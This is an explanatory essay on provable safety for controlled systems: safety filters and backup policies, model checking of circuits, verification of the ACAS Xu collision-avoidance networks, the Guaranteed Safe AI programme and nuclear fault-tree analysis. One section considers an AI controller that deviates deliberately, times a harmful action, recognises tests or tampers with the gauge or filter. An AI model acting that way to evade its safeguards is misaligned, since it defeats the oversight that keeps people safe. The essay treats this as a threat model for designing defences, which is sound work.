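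Model predictive shielding simulates one control interval under the nominal policy, followed by a backup policy. If the simulated path avoids harm and ends in the safe set, the nominal policy runs for that interval. Otherwise the backup takes over. This switch is safe because the previous check showed that the backup could reach the safe set from there without harm.

The robotics algorithm gatekeeper runs the same simulation for many switching times, up to a limit, and looks for the longest stretch of nominal operation that still ends in a successful backup. Kim and colleagues prove that model predictive shielding is the special case with only one switching time. Gatekeeper therefore lets the nominal policy run in every state where shielding does.

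A backup control barrier function keeps the system inside the set of states from which the backup policy would succeed. Rather than switch between policies, it solves a small optimisation problem at each moment to pick the command closest to the nominal one, from those that don't bring the system towards the edge of that set too fast.

Kim and colleagues tested all three in simulation, averaging over five trials per scenario. In the first scenario, a robot must travel down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly sweeps through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy is to hide in a side pocket. In the second, a car drives in a clear lane with another vehicle beside it, and the backup policy is to move to an empty lane further over.

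| Method | Time under nominal policy, hallway | Reached the goal in the hallway? | Time under nominal policy, highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

With the first two methods, the robot kept retreating to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. On the highway, they started unnecessary lane changes when the car's own lane was clear. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the whole approach, because the filter tests whether the backup would be safe and may interfere even when carrying on would be safe too. Results also depend on the quality of the backup and the accuracy of the model. A poor backup works from fewer states, so the filter has to step in more often.

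These percentages don't show how much gatekeeper relies on the nominal policy, which matters if the system may depart from it. In some of the extra states gatekeeper accepts, the backup would fail if it started soon, and works only after the nominal policy has run for a while. During that time, the guarantee depends on the nominal policy doing what the simulation predicted. In the hallway, the certified stretch of nominal operation averaged 6 seconds with gatekeeper and 0.06 seconds with shielding. If the nominal policy itself is in doubt, the shorter stretch is safer, unless the filter stores the checked commands and carries them out itself.

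The methods in the review also predict a single path, without disturbances. Hsu and colleagues describe a robust version of shielding that computes every state the system could reach under a given set of disturbances and allows an action only if every possible path ends in the safe set.

### A backup for cars in traffic

In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) built a layer of this kind for cars. It sits between the path planner and the steering controller and repeats four steps in every planning cycle.

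1. It predicts every legal movement of the other road users, allowing for measurement errors.
2. It computes a set of states in which the car can stay safe indefinitely, for example by braking or by moving to another lane.
3. It finds the last moment at which the intended path is still inside that set, and plans a fail-safe path from there.
4. It stores both paths in memory, and the car may follow the intended one up to that moment.

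If any step fails or takes too long, the car follows the fail-safe path from the previous cycle. Pek proves by induction that this keeps the car safe. The car starts in a safe state, such as standing still in a safe place. In each later cycle, it either receives a newly checked pair of paths or still has the old fail-safe path, which remains valid because the prediction already covered everything the other road users could legally do. The proof requires no assumptions about the planner. It shows that the car will not cause a collision as long as other road users behave legally, but not that the car will never be in one.

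Pek tested the layer in 127 drives with a BMW 7-series on a fenced track in August 2018. Some drives used a planner that Pek calls malicious, which aimed for random speeds and swung randomly from side to side. In one of these, the planner accelerated the car to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy vehicle. The fail-safe path took over after 7 seconds, and the car stopped directly in front of the dummy. In another, the car swerved round the dummy at about 13 metres per second.

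The static obstacles on the track were foam dummies, but the moving cars and the pedestrians' movements were simulated. For complex traffic, Pek applied the layer to recordings from Munich, including a left turn across oncoming vehicles and a cycle lane. These tests support the claim that the method runs fast enough on a real car and that the car can follow the emergency paths, but they cannot show how often real road users move outside the predicted set.

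Pek also used the layer with a program that learned by trial and error to change lanes on a simulated three-lane motorway. In ten test scenarios of about 500 seconds each, the program never collided while the layer was on, and it averaged 17.3 metres per second against a target of 19.5. With the layer off, it crashed in nine of the ten scenarios, once after only 30 seconds.

The experiment shows that a learned policy can come to depend completely on its filter, in which case an approver should treat any loss of the filter as an emergency. The program had trained with the layer on, so it had never had to learn to avoid collisions. For the same reason, the contrast doesn't measure how much the layer would improve an ordinary driving program.

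A filter can also keep a car safe but make it too cautious to be useful. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the off-ramp when they could not find a safe gap to merge into. Pek reports that the layer did not make the car overly cautious in recorded traffic. Matthias Althoff, Pek's supervisor, says in TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles* that simulations showed no loss of driving performance.

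### When the system chooses when to deviate

The probabilities calculated earlier apply to accidental deviations. Some systems may instead deviate for a reason, for instance because a learned controller gains something by it. The reason can persist from one step to the next, and then the deviations are not independent. Under the second tank policy, three wrong fills in a row take the tank from level 3 to an overflow without any surge. If a controller does this once in 30,000 minutes, or about three weeks, an overflow is certain in that time, although the average error rate is still 0.0001. With independent deviations at the same rate, the chance of three in a row in that time would be about 3 in 100 million.

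A system that chooses its actions can also choose when to depart from the policy. Under the first policy, a random wrong "fill" is usually harmless, because it does damage only if it coincides with level 4 and a surge. A controller that can see the level and anticipate the surge can cause that damage with one wrong action. The harm may not be visible when the action happens. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, give the example of a car whose steering is wrong for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road but may already have left the viability kernel, in which case nothing the driver does next can keep it on the road.

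Average error rates are therefore a poor guide to such a system. The bound T²ε remains true, but the system can produce its worst case by deviating once, early, and never returning to the intended behaviour. An ε of 0.0001 gives one expected departure over 10,000 steps. Estimating ε is also harder, because a test samples only the system's behaviour during the test, and some AI models can recognise tests. A program like the boat's, which estimates disturbances from recent measurements, has the same weakness because it assumes that disturbances change slowly. A controller that behaves well for a month and then changes abruptly violates that assumption.

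If the system departs from its certified policy, the relevant outcome is the worst one that any sequence of available actions can cause. For the unfiltered tank, that is an overflow, whichever policy is certified. This would be irrelevant if the controller were certain to follow its policy, but the certificate is no evidence that it will.

### What a backup outside the system can still guarantee

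A filter's guarantee still holds when the system changes policy, because the filter limits which actions are available. Hsu and colleagues prove that if the backup can keep the system safe from its starting state, a correct filter keeps it safe under every possible task policy, including one that waits, learns or actively seeks the harm. The filter passes an action only if the backup would still work after every possible disturbance. The backup therefore also works from the next state, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

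Wabersich and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated pendulum balanced upright. For six seconds the controller commands full torque, reversing direction every two seconds, to push the pendulum past its limits. A simple filter keeps the pendulum within them throughout, but it leaves a large margin unused and switches rapidly between commands, which would be undesirable in a real motor.

This is still forward certification, but it certifies the backup rather than the main policy, and the filter repeats it from each new state. It doesn't need a complete map of the routes to harm, but the designer must find a backup that works from enough states for the system to do its job.

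The proof also requires that every action passes through the filter, and that the system cannot alter the filter, the backup or the measurements they use. In practice, this is what enforcing the backup outside the system means. The world model has to include everything else the system can do to its surroundings, and the unsafe states have to include every harm that matters. For example, the tank's filter prevents overflows, but a controller could still keep the tank empty.

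The filter also has to be more reliable when the system departs from the policy deliberately. Suppose the filter fails independently with probability 0.0001 each minute. If the controller follows the first policy except for equally rare, accidental errors, an overflow requires both to fail in the same minute, and the chance of that in 10,000 minutes is about 0.01%. If the controller requests "fill" every minute, a filter failure alone can cause an overflow, and the chance of at least one such failure over the same period is 63%. Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards is valid only when their failures are independent.

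Measurement errors matter for the same reason. If the gauge reads one unit low, the filter allows a "fill" at a true level of 4, and a surge then overflows the tank. Blocking "fill" at readings of 3 and above restores the proof for gauge errors of up to one unit. But if the controller can tamper with the gauge, the error can be any size, and no fixed margin below a full tank is enough.

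## Computer-checked proofs for circuits, aircraft controllers and AI agents

A person can check the tank's certificate in a minute. A processor or an aircraft controller has far too many states to check by hand, so engineers use a verifier, a program that checks a safety claim against a model of the system. The verifier may prove the claim, return a route to harm, or run out of time or memory.

### Searching circuits for routes to failure

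A circuit's state is a list of stored bits, which change at each clock tick. With 300 bits there are 2^300 possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In symbolic model checking, a verifier therefore describes whole sets of states with logical formulas. It checks the formulas with a SAT solver, a program that either finds true-or-false values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist.

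*Revisiting Assumptions Ordering in CAR-Based Model Checking* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the two basic searches. A forward search begins with the starting states and in each round adds every state that can come next. A backward search begins with the bad states and adds every state that can come just before. Either search finds a bug if it connects a starting state to a bad one, and proves the circuit safe if it runs out of new states before that. A circuit has to be safe for every input, so the two searches must reach the same verdict, but one may take far longer than the other.

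Bounded model checking describes a whole route in a single formula, so it does not have to choose a direction. The formula requires the first state to be a permitted start, each later state to follow from the one before, and the state after k steps to be bad. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they give a route to failure. If it finds none, the program increases k. This method is very fast at finding bugs a few steps from the start, but a circuit with no failure within 50 steps may still fail at step 51.

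IC3, also called property-directed reachability, can also prove safety, because it looks for an inductive invariant. It keeps a series of over-approximations of the states the system can reach within one step, two steps and so on. It checks whether any state in the last of these can step into a bad state. If one can, IC3 checks whether any state in the previous over-approximation leads to that one, and continues backward. If this chain reaches an initial state, the system has a bug. If no earlier state leads to the one being checked, IC3 uses the solver's reason to remove that state and many similar ones from the over-approximation. When two neighbouring over-approximations become identical, they are an invariant and the proof is finished.

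Suppose the tank's policy fills at levels 0 to 2, drains at 3 and 4, and wrongly fills at 5. Only level 5 leads to an overflow, and no lower level leads to 5. IC3 therefore removes level 5, and the remaining levels, 0 to 4, are an invariant. IC3 takes one step back from the overflow and does not have to compute that the policy visits only levels 2, 3 and 4.

Complementary approximate reachability (CAR) keeps a set of states that the program has actually reached from the start, and a series of over-approximations of the states that can reach the harm within a given number of steps. The program checks whether a state it has reached can step into one of these over-approximations. If it can, the program has reached a new state and searches from there for a state one step closer to the harm. If it can't, the solver returns a few bits that explain why, and the program removes every state that shares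 those bits. CAR can also run with the two directions swapped.

Dong and colleagues tested how well these methods find bugs in 438 circuits from hardware verification competitions, all either known to be faulty or still unresolved. Their own version, Hybrid-CAR, restarts whenever a time limit runs out. At each restart, it changes the order in which it passes a state's bits to the solver, because the order affects which bits the solver returns as the reason for its result.

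| Method | Bugs found within an hour |
|---|---|
| Hybrid-CAR | 166 |
| Best earlier combination of CAR and bounded checking | 161 |
| Bounded model checking | 159 |
| Earlier version of CAR | 146 |
| IC3 | 140 at most |

Both versions of CAR work backward from the harm, over-approximating the states that can lead to it, so the 20 extra bugs came from better ordering and restarts. Those details can matter a lot. On one circuit, the program finished its first five rounds in under a second and then spent more than 50 minutes on the tenth, by which time it had collected 110,235 states.

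Running two different methods also helped more than running one for longer. Five more hours of bounded checking found six more bugs, while an hour of Hybrid-CAR found 19 that bounded checking had missed in its first hour. Together the two found 178 of the 184 bugs that any of the methods found in an hour.

This benchmark gives little evidence about proving safety, because Dong and colleagues did not test proofs. They describe IC3 as good at proofs and weaker at finding bugs, but earlier comparisons that they cite found that CAR proves some circuits safe that IC3 cannot, and IC3 proves some that CAR cannot. Both methods also use information from both ends of the search, so it would be wrong to conclude that backward search is for bugs and forward search is for proofs. An engineer with the resources to do so should run several methods.

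Bugs have one practical advantage over proofs because anyone can check them without trusting the verifier, whereas a bare answer of "safe" is only as reliable as the program that gave it. Dong and colleagues confirmed every failure they found by running it through a separate program.

### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance network

The best-known test case for verifying neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the best advice for each kind of encounter in advance and stored it in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the table still exceeds two gigabytes after being reduced by a factor of about 180. Recent versions of one flight management computer have only 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks,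 which together need less than three megabytes, to imitate the table.

Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It uses the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds to score five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

An engineer can look up every entry in a table, but a network that compresses the table also gives answers between the entries, and any of those could be wrong. Developers had simulated 1.5 million encounters, but this could not rule out a bad answer in others.

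*Reluplex* (2017) presents a verifier built for such networks. Each network has 300 hidden units. A unit is on when its input is positive, and it passes that input along. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. If an analyst knew which units were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve, but there are 2^300 combinations. Reluplex first solves the linear part without enforcing the on-or-off rule. It then corrects the units that violate the rule one at a time, and splits the problem into two cases only when a unit keeps violating it. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

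The program checked ten properties of the form "for these inputs, the advice is never that".

- Six held in every network tested. Two of these say that the network never answers "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead.
- One held in 41 networks, after about 110 hours of computing, and the program ran out of time on the other four.
- One failed in 35 of 36 networks. The developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable.
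- One failed in the single network tested, which disagreed with the table. The developers planned to retrain it.
- One check ran out of time.

These were advances in verification, and the failed property exposed an actual fault. But the properties that held do not establish whether the aircraft will collide. A network that always orders a turn when an intruder is ahead may order a turn that is too weak, or reverse it a few seconds later. Checking for collisions requires modeling how the aircraft move in response and what the network advises next.

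The proofs themselves can also be wrong, because the program uses ordinary rounded computer arithmetic. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. The program measures the accumulated error and corrects for it, but according to *Reluplex*, this does not guarantee a correct verdict.

### Working backward from the collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove, under four assumptions, that the whole system avoids collisions.

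- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The aircraft under control also keeps a constant speed, and follows all advice exactly and immediately.
- The sensors are perfect.
- A collision counts only if it shows up at one of the once-a-second moments when the system gives advice.

All of these assumptions favour the system. Proving it safe under them would show little about real flights, but a collision can't easily be blamed on harsh assumptions. Bak and Tran counted a collision whenever the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

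Their program works as follows.

1. It divides all the collision states into small cells. With positions in 500-foot squares, speeds in bands of 100 feet per second and headings in slices of 1.5 degrees, there are 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, it computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, given the last piece of advice.
3. It rounds those earlier states to the grid and runs the networks on them. It keeps only the states in which a network would really have given that advice.
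4. It repeats the last two steps until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. That is beyond the system's range, so it counts as a starting state.

Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so the program only has to run the networks, without analysing their internal structure. The method therefore works for a network of any size or design. However, any route it finds belongs to a system with rounded inputs, so Bak and Tran replayed each route on the original networks. If there was no collision, they made the cells smaller and searched again.

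The first collisions in the original system usually turned up in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but too late to avoid it. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, the intruder comes from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back. Without the system, there would have been no collision. In a third case, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from weak left to strong right just before the crash. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, so the network receives a very different number even though the direction has hardly changed.

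Researchers had studied the 45 networks for years by then, but the earlier proofs did not reveal these failures because they covered only single answers, and a collision results from many answers in a row. Searching forward through the whole loop would also have found the collisions, at least in principle. Searching backward was convenient because the collision zone is a circle 500 feet in radius, while the possible starting points surround the aircraft at a distance of more than 11 miles.

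Random simulation could also find failures here, but only common ones. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for aircraft at the same height and found an average of about 17 collisions per batch. Almost all involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When the height difference was changing, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch.

| Fastest controlled aircraft in a collision (feet per second) | 150 million simulations | Backward search |
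|---|---|---|
| Same height throughout | 452 | 882 |
| Height difference changing | 343 | 964 |

The backward search proved safety only for aircraft flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, in a calculation that took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cells. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that all speeds above about 450 feet per second were safe. The proof applies only to the system with rounded inputs, so the manufacturer would have to install the rounding step in the aircraft to benefit from it.

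Bak and Tran also compared their method with an earlier forward analysis of a simplified system. The forward analysis had taken 227 processor-hours, while theirs took about two (60.6 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors), even though their networks were larger. But the forward analysis covered the networks' real inputs and could allow for sensor errors and slow pilots. Much of the speedup probably came from the rounding rather than from searching backward.

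### Proofs that cover the whole loop

Properties of a neural network's individual outputs can still be enough to prove safety, if they are the right properties. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a control envelope, which lists the actions allowed in each state, and a proof that any controller that stays within it is safe for an unlimited time. From this they derive a single property, that the network's output is an allowed action in every state the proof covers. If a verifier confirms that property, the safety proof applies to the network.

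For a car following another, the envelope always allows full braking, but it allows gentler actions only where a formula shows there is enough room. The network can choose among the allowed actions for comfort or fuel economy.

The envelope already contains the information about physics and future moves that the ten earlier properties lacked. It is in effect a map of which actions are dangerous where, so this forward proof was possible because someone had already made that map. For the vertical version of the collision-avoidance system, Teuber and colleagues took the envelope from earlier work. The resulting property was so complicated that a simple method could have split it into as many as 39 trillion separate questions, while their method needed about 19,000.

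Teuber and colleagues checked the networks for an intruder in level flight, with a separate network for each of eight previous pieces of advice. The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe. The other six sometimes gave unsafe advice, and the program listed every region of inputs where this happened, between 5,259 and 49,428 regions per network. In one example, a network advises the pilot to descend after earlier advice to climb, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. The two safe networks also failed in some encounters when the intruder could climb or descend. They did not examine "clear of conflict" advice.

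Such a list is more useful to a designer than a verdict of "unsafe" alone, because it shows where to retrain the network or install a backup. It may also contain states that no real flight would reach, since the check covers every state in the invariant.

Christensen and colleagues correct the network's mistakes instead of proving that it makes none. They run the network on every point of the grid and store the right answer wherever the network is wrong. In operation, the system checks these stored answers first and uses the network only if the point is not listed. The combination therefore always agrees with the original table at the grid points. In their best designs, the network alone was right for at least 97 per cent of the points, and the network and corrections together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for a simplified horizontal system. The tables for the full systems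 are up to 10,000 times larger than that table, so it is unclear how well the method would work for them.

The guarantee does not apply between the grid points. More importantly, Christensen and colleagues prove agreement with the table, but the table may be wrong, and even a perfect copy of an unsafe table is unsafe. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier researchers had shown the original proposal for ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, to be unsafe.

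### Meeting in the middle

In forward analysis of a neural controller, each step over-approximates the result of the one before, so the errors build up, and after enough steps the computed set may be too wide to prove anything.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaBRIC, which replaces the last few forward steps with backward ones. To show that a system stays out of an unsafe region for 50 steps, it might compute 47 steps forward from the start and 3 steps backward from the unsafe region. The system is safe if none of the forward sets touches the unsafe region and the last one doesn't touch any of the backward sets. This works because any route to the unsafe region must either arrive within 47 steps or, at step 47, be in both the last forward set and one of the backward sets.

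FaBRIC can also prove that a system reaches its goal. The backward set must then contain only states from which the system is certain to reach it, and the last forward set must lie entirely inside that backward set. Over-approximating the backward set would be unsafe because it might then include states from which the system misses the goal.

Working backward through a neural network is hard because the program has to find every input that could have produced a given output. It starts by assuming only that the earlier state was somewhere in the operating range. It then computes a smaller box that must contain that state, uses this box as the new range, and repeats until the box stops shrinking much. On a model of an aircraft's orientation, repetition made the final box about 200 times smaller. Each backward step still usually takes longer than a forward one, so Akinwande and colleagues use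 at least three forward steps for every backward step.

They tested FaBRIC on three standard problems, each with three sizes of network. The times below, in seconds, are for the largest networks.

| System | State variables | Hidden units | Time covered | Forward only | FaBRIC, avoids harm | FaBRIC, reaches goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 600 | 2 s | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| Car | 4 | 1,000 | 10 s | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
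| Aircraft orientation | 6 | 384 | 1 s | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

One forward run answers both questions, so a fair comparison adds the two FaBRIC times. By that measure, FaBRIC was 3.7 times as fast as the forward method for the car, about half as fast for the aircraft, and far slower for the cart, where the forward method was already quick. For someone who only needs to know about harm, FaBRIC would be faster in two of the three cases.

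The problems are also small. The forward method needed two hours to verify one second of an aircraft's rotation from a narrow range of starting positions. Akinwande and colleagues have considerably reduced the computation some of these proofs need, but a system with six state variables is still far simpler than a robot in a kitchen, and simpler still than an AI agent with internet access.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

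Some researchers nevertheless want proofs of this kind for the most capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model, either as a proof or as a limit on the probability of failure.

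Their main reason is that testing cannot show that failures are absent. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the use of models, but bridge engineers estimate the loads and add a generous margin rather than prove that a bridge will stand.

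Dalrymple and colleagues rank each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few narrow properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
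| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failure | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, where the program can at least report how much it has left unchecked. But a high level in one component does not make up for a low level in another. A level 1 world model is a trained simulator that nobody understands, so even a level 10 proof about it shows only that the AI system is safe in the simulator.

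According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The same formula applies to a controller that occasionally deviates from its policy. Over 10,000 steps, an error rate of one in 10,000 guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of safety. Guaranteeing 99 per cent over the same number of steps would require an error rate of about one in a million.

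The most demanding part of the definition is that the world model should cover every future effect of the AI system and its surroundings that matters for the specification. A forward proof follows one system, but it is valid only if the model omits no relevant route to harm. The model doesn't need to list those routes. The laws of motion, for example, cover every way two aircraft can collide, including ways nobody has thought of. But someone still has to decide which mechanisms to include, and the natural way to do that is to start from the harm and ask what could cause it.

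Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs were about software, and their model left out the properties that the attackers used.

### Whether anyone can build the world model

Critics of the programme doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the dangers that matter most. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make anything harmful would require predicting whether a new virus would harm people. The model would have to represent the virus, the human body and how the two interact over months or years, which no one can do today. Even perfect knowledge of the laws of physics would not be enough because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

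One reply is to prove something narrower. A machine could refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens, or accept only sequences that a safety board has approved. The proof then only has to show that the machine compares sequences correctly and that nobody can bypass the comparison. This is much more realistic and would be valuable, but the people who write the list still have to decide which sequences are harmful, which is the hard part. If they approve a harmful sequence by mistake, the machine will make it even though the proof is correct.

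Supporters also answer that a world model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly propose to model people by a set of possible behaviours and to require safety for all of them. This is over-approximation again, with the usual drawback that safety can't be proved if the set is too wide.

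How much this drawback matters depends on the system. A robot arm in a locked cage can be safe whatever the people outside do, so a very crude model of them is enough. A chatbot's answers cause harm mainly through what people do with them. If the model of users includes everything a person might do, almost any useful answer could lead to harm, and the proof fails. If it rules out some of that behaviour, someone has to show that real people won't behave that way. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about this, and nobody has yet shown a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and restrictive enough to prove much about a general-purpose assistant.

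Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more ambitiously, that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world. They conclude that if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. But a system could cause harm using a model that predicts the results of just one plan, and it could choose a plan whose results are easy to predict, whereas a safety proof needs a model that covers every plan the system might choose.

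The best reply from advocates of "guaranteed safe" AI is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. A tester who declares a system safe also assumes that real use will resemble the tests. Explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, and some can be monitored during operation so that a backup takes over when one fails. Critics have asked why a guaranteed system would need monitoring. The guarantee holds only if the assumptions do, and monitoring checks some of them. This is a sensible design, but the name "guaranteed safe" is misleading, particularly to readers who don't see the conditions.

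Formal proofs have also traditionally taken years of expert work. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI systems would take over much of this work, and they have since become very good at producing machine-checked proofs. This removes a large part of the difficulty with the verifier. It helps less with the world model, because a proof checker only checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the model matches the world.

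### What a checked proof takes on trust

Finding a proof may take an enormous program, but Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check one. An approver therefore doesn't have to trust, or even understand, the AI system that wrote the proof. If the checker accepts it, the stated claim follows from the stated assumptions, which is a guarantee that testing can't provide.

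Many verifiers don't produce a proof that a separate program can check. When Reluplex reports that a property holds, the user has to trust the entire program, including its rounded arithmetic. An approver should therefore ask whether there is a proof file and what checked it.

The formal claim may also differ from what people want. The claim that a network never answers "clear of conflict" when an intruder is ahead is precise and sounds safe, but networks that satisfied it still steered aircraft into collisions. A checker cannot detect this problem, because the mistake is in the choice of claim. Similarly, a proof that a spacecraft's landing software has no programming errors does not show that its parachute will open.

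Finally, the system in use has to be the one the proof covers. For a network file, someone can easily check this by comparing the installed copy with the verified one. For a machine, someone has to inspect the parts and rule out manufacturing faults and tampering. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building hardware from simple verified components that reveal tampering. A person who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect it, and has to rely on the company or an outside auditor to say which system is answering.

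## What accident records show about lists of routes to harm

A proof covers only the mechanisms that someone chose to include in its world model. In nuclear power, aviation and medicine, engineers usually start by listing the ways a system could cause harm. For the tank, such a list could be complete because the model had only a few levels and two actions. A power station has too many states for anyone to go through, so its list depends on what the writers know and can imagine. A good way to test such a list is to compare it with what later went wrong.

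### Four ways to write the list

A fault tree starts from the accident. The analyst writes down what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those things, and stops at failures common enough to have a known rate. An "and" gate joins causes that must all happen, and an "or" gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

Suppose the tank gets two safeguards against overfilling, a float switch that closes the inlet and an alarm that calls an operator. Each fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. The tank overflows only if both fail, so the two failures go under an "and" gate. If the failures are independent, the chance of an overflow is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

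Then someone notices that both safeguards run off the same power supply, which is dead one time in 10,000. A dead supply disables both at once, so it goes under an "or" gate alongside the failure of the pair.

| Route to an overflow | Chance each time the safeguards have to act |
|---|---|
| Switch and alarm fail separately | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Shared power supply is dead | 1 in 10,000 |
| Either of these | about 1 in 9,900 |

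The true figure is about 100 times worse than the first estimate. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it changes which fixes are worth making. A third safeguard on the same supply would cut the probability in the first row to 1 in a billion but leave the total at about 1 in 10,000. Giving the alarm its own, equally reliable supply would cut the total to about 1 in 800,000.

An event tree starts from a fault, such as a jammed inlet valve, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. The analyst multiplies the chances along each branch. Once the switch has failed, the chance that the alarm fails too is about 9 per cent, because one of the likelier reasons for the switch's failure is a dead power supply, which would also disable the alarm. An analyst can easily make the mistake of using the alarm's overall chance of failure, 1 in 1,000, instead.

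Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) also runs forward, but it starts from a parts list. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works out the effects. This would catch a power supply failure even if the person drawing the fault tree had stopped at the switch and the alarm. But analysts usually consider one failure at a time, so FMEA can miss an accident caused by two failures together.

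The newest of the four is STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis. *STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) gives it the same goal as the older methods but a different theory of what causes accidents. Harm may follow even when every part works, because a person or program gives the wrong command. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what information they get back. For each command, the analyst then looks for situations in which giving it, withholding it, giving it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon would be harmful. For the tank, "fill at level 4" is an unsafe control action, and one reason a controller might take it is a gauge that reads too low.

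*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) calls it "feckless" to argue over whether one method is better than another. A reactor has perhaps billions of possible accident sequences, and fault trees, event trees and FMEA are ways to pick out a few that are important and manageable. Each can miss an important sequence. Trees also represent some events poorly because their gates allow only "yes" or "no", whereas a valve can leak and a fire can be of any size.

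### The Reactor Safety Study

The nuclear industry tried to calculate the chance of a disaster long before it had a workable method. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, traces the idea to a 1953 memorandum by a statistician at General Electric, which ran the Hanford weapons reactors. The plan was to work out the chance of each small failure in a chain and combine those chances. General Electric's staff struggled to imagine all the paths to failure, and in 1964 they admitted they had not succeeded. Regulators relied instead on engineers' judgement about which accidents were credible, and required each plant to withstand those.

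Fault trees, which came from the Minuteman missile programme, revived the idea. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission started a study under Norm Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. More than 50 people worked on it for three years, using event trees and fault trees to estimate how often a reactor core would melt. Their estimate was about once in 20,000 years of operation per reactor. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study in October 1975.

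Seven months before the study was published, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shown how several safeguards could fail together. Lewis and colleagues report that the fire disabled systems meant to back each other up, partly because the builders had broken the rules for separating their cables. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves. They could no longer keep the pressure low, and the only water still reaching the reactor came from a small pump meant for another purpose. The staff repaired the valves in time. A reader of the study would not have identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

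Rasmussen's team did analyse the fire afterwards, and estimated a 1 in 300 chance that it would have melted the core. One step in that calculation treated the loss of the last four valves as random, which gave a 63 per cent chance that they would have failed sooner. In fact the four shared an air tank, which had run out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that has just done 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15 per cent chance of doing 500 on the next.

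Lewis and colleagues were harsher about the study's handling of common causes. To estimate how often three neighbouring control rods would fail together, the study's team calculated two extremes. If the rods failed independently, the chance was one in a trillion. If one in a hundred single-rod failures also made the other two rods fail, the chance was one in a million. The team multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gives one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, 500 times higher, and the evidence didn't favour either method of averaging. Lewis and colleagues recommended giving a range in such cases instead of a single number.

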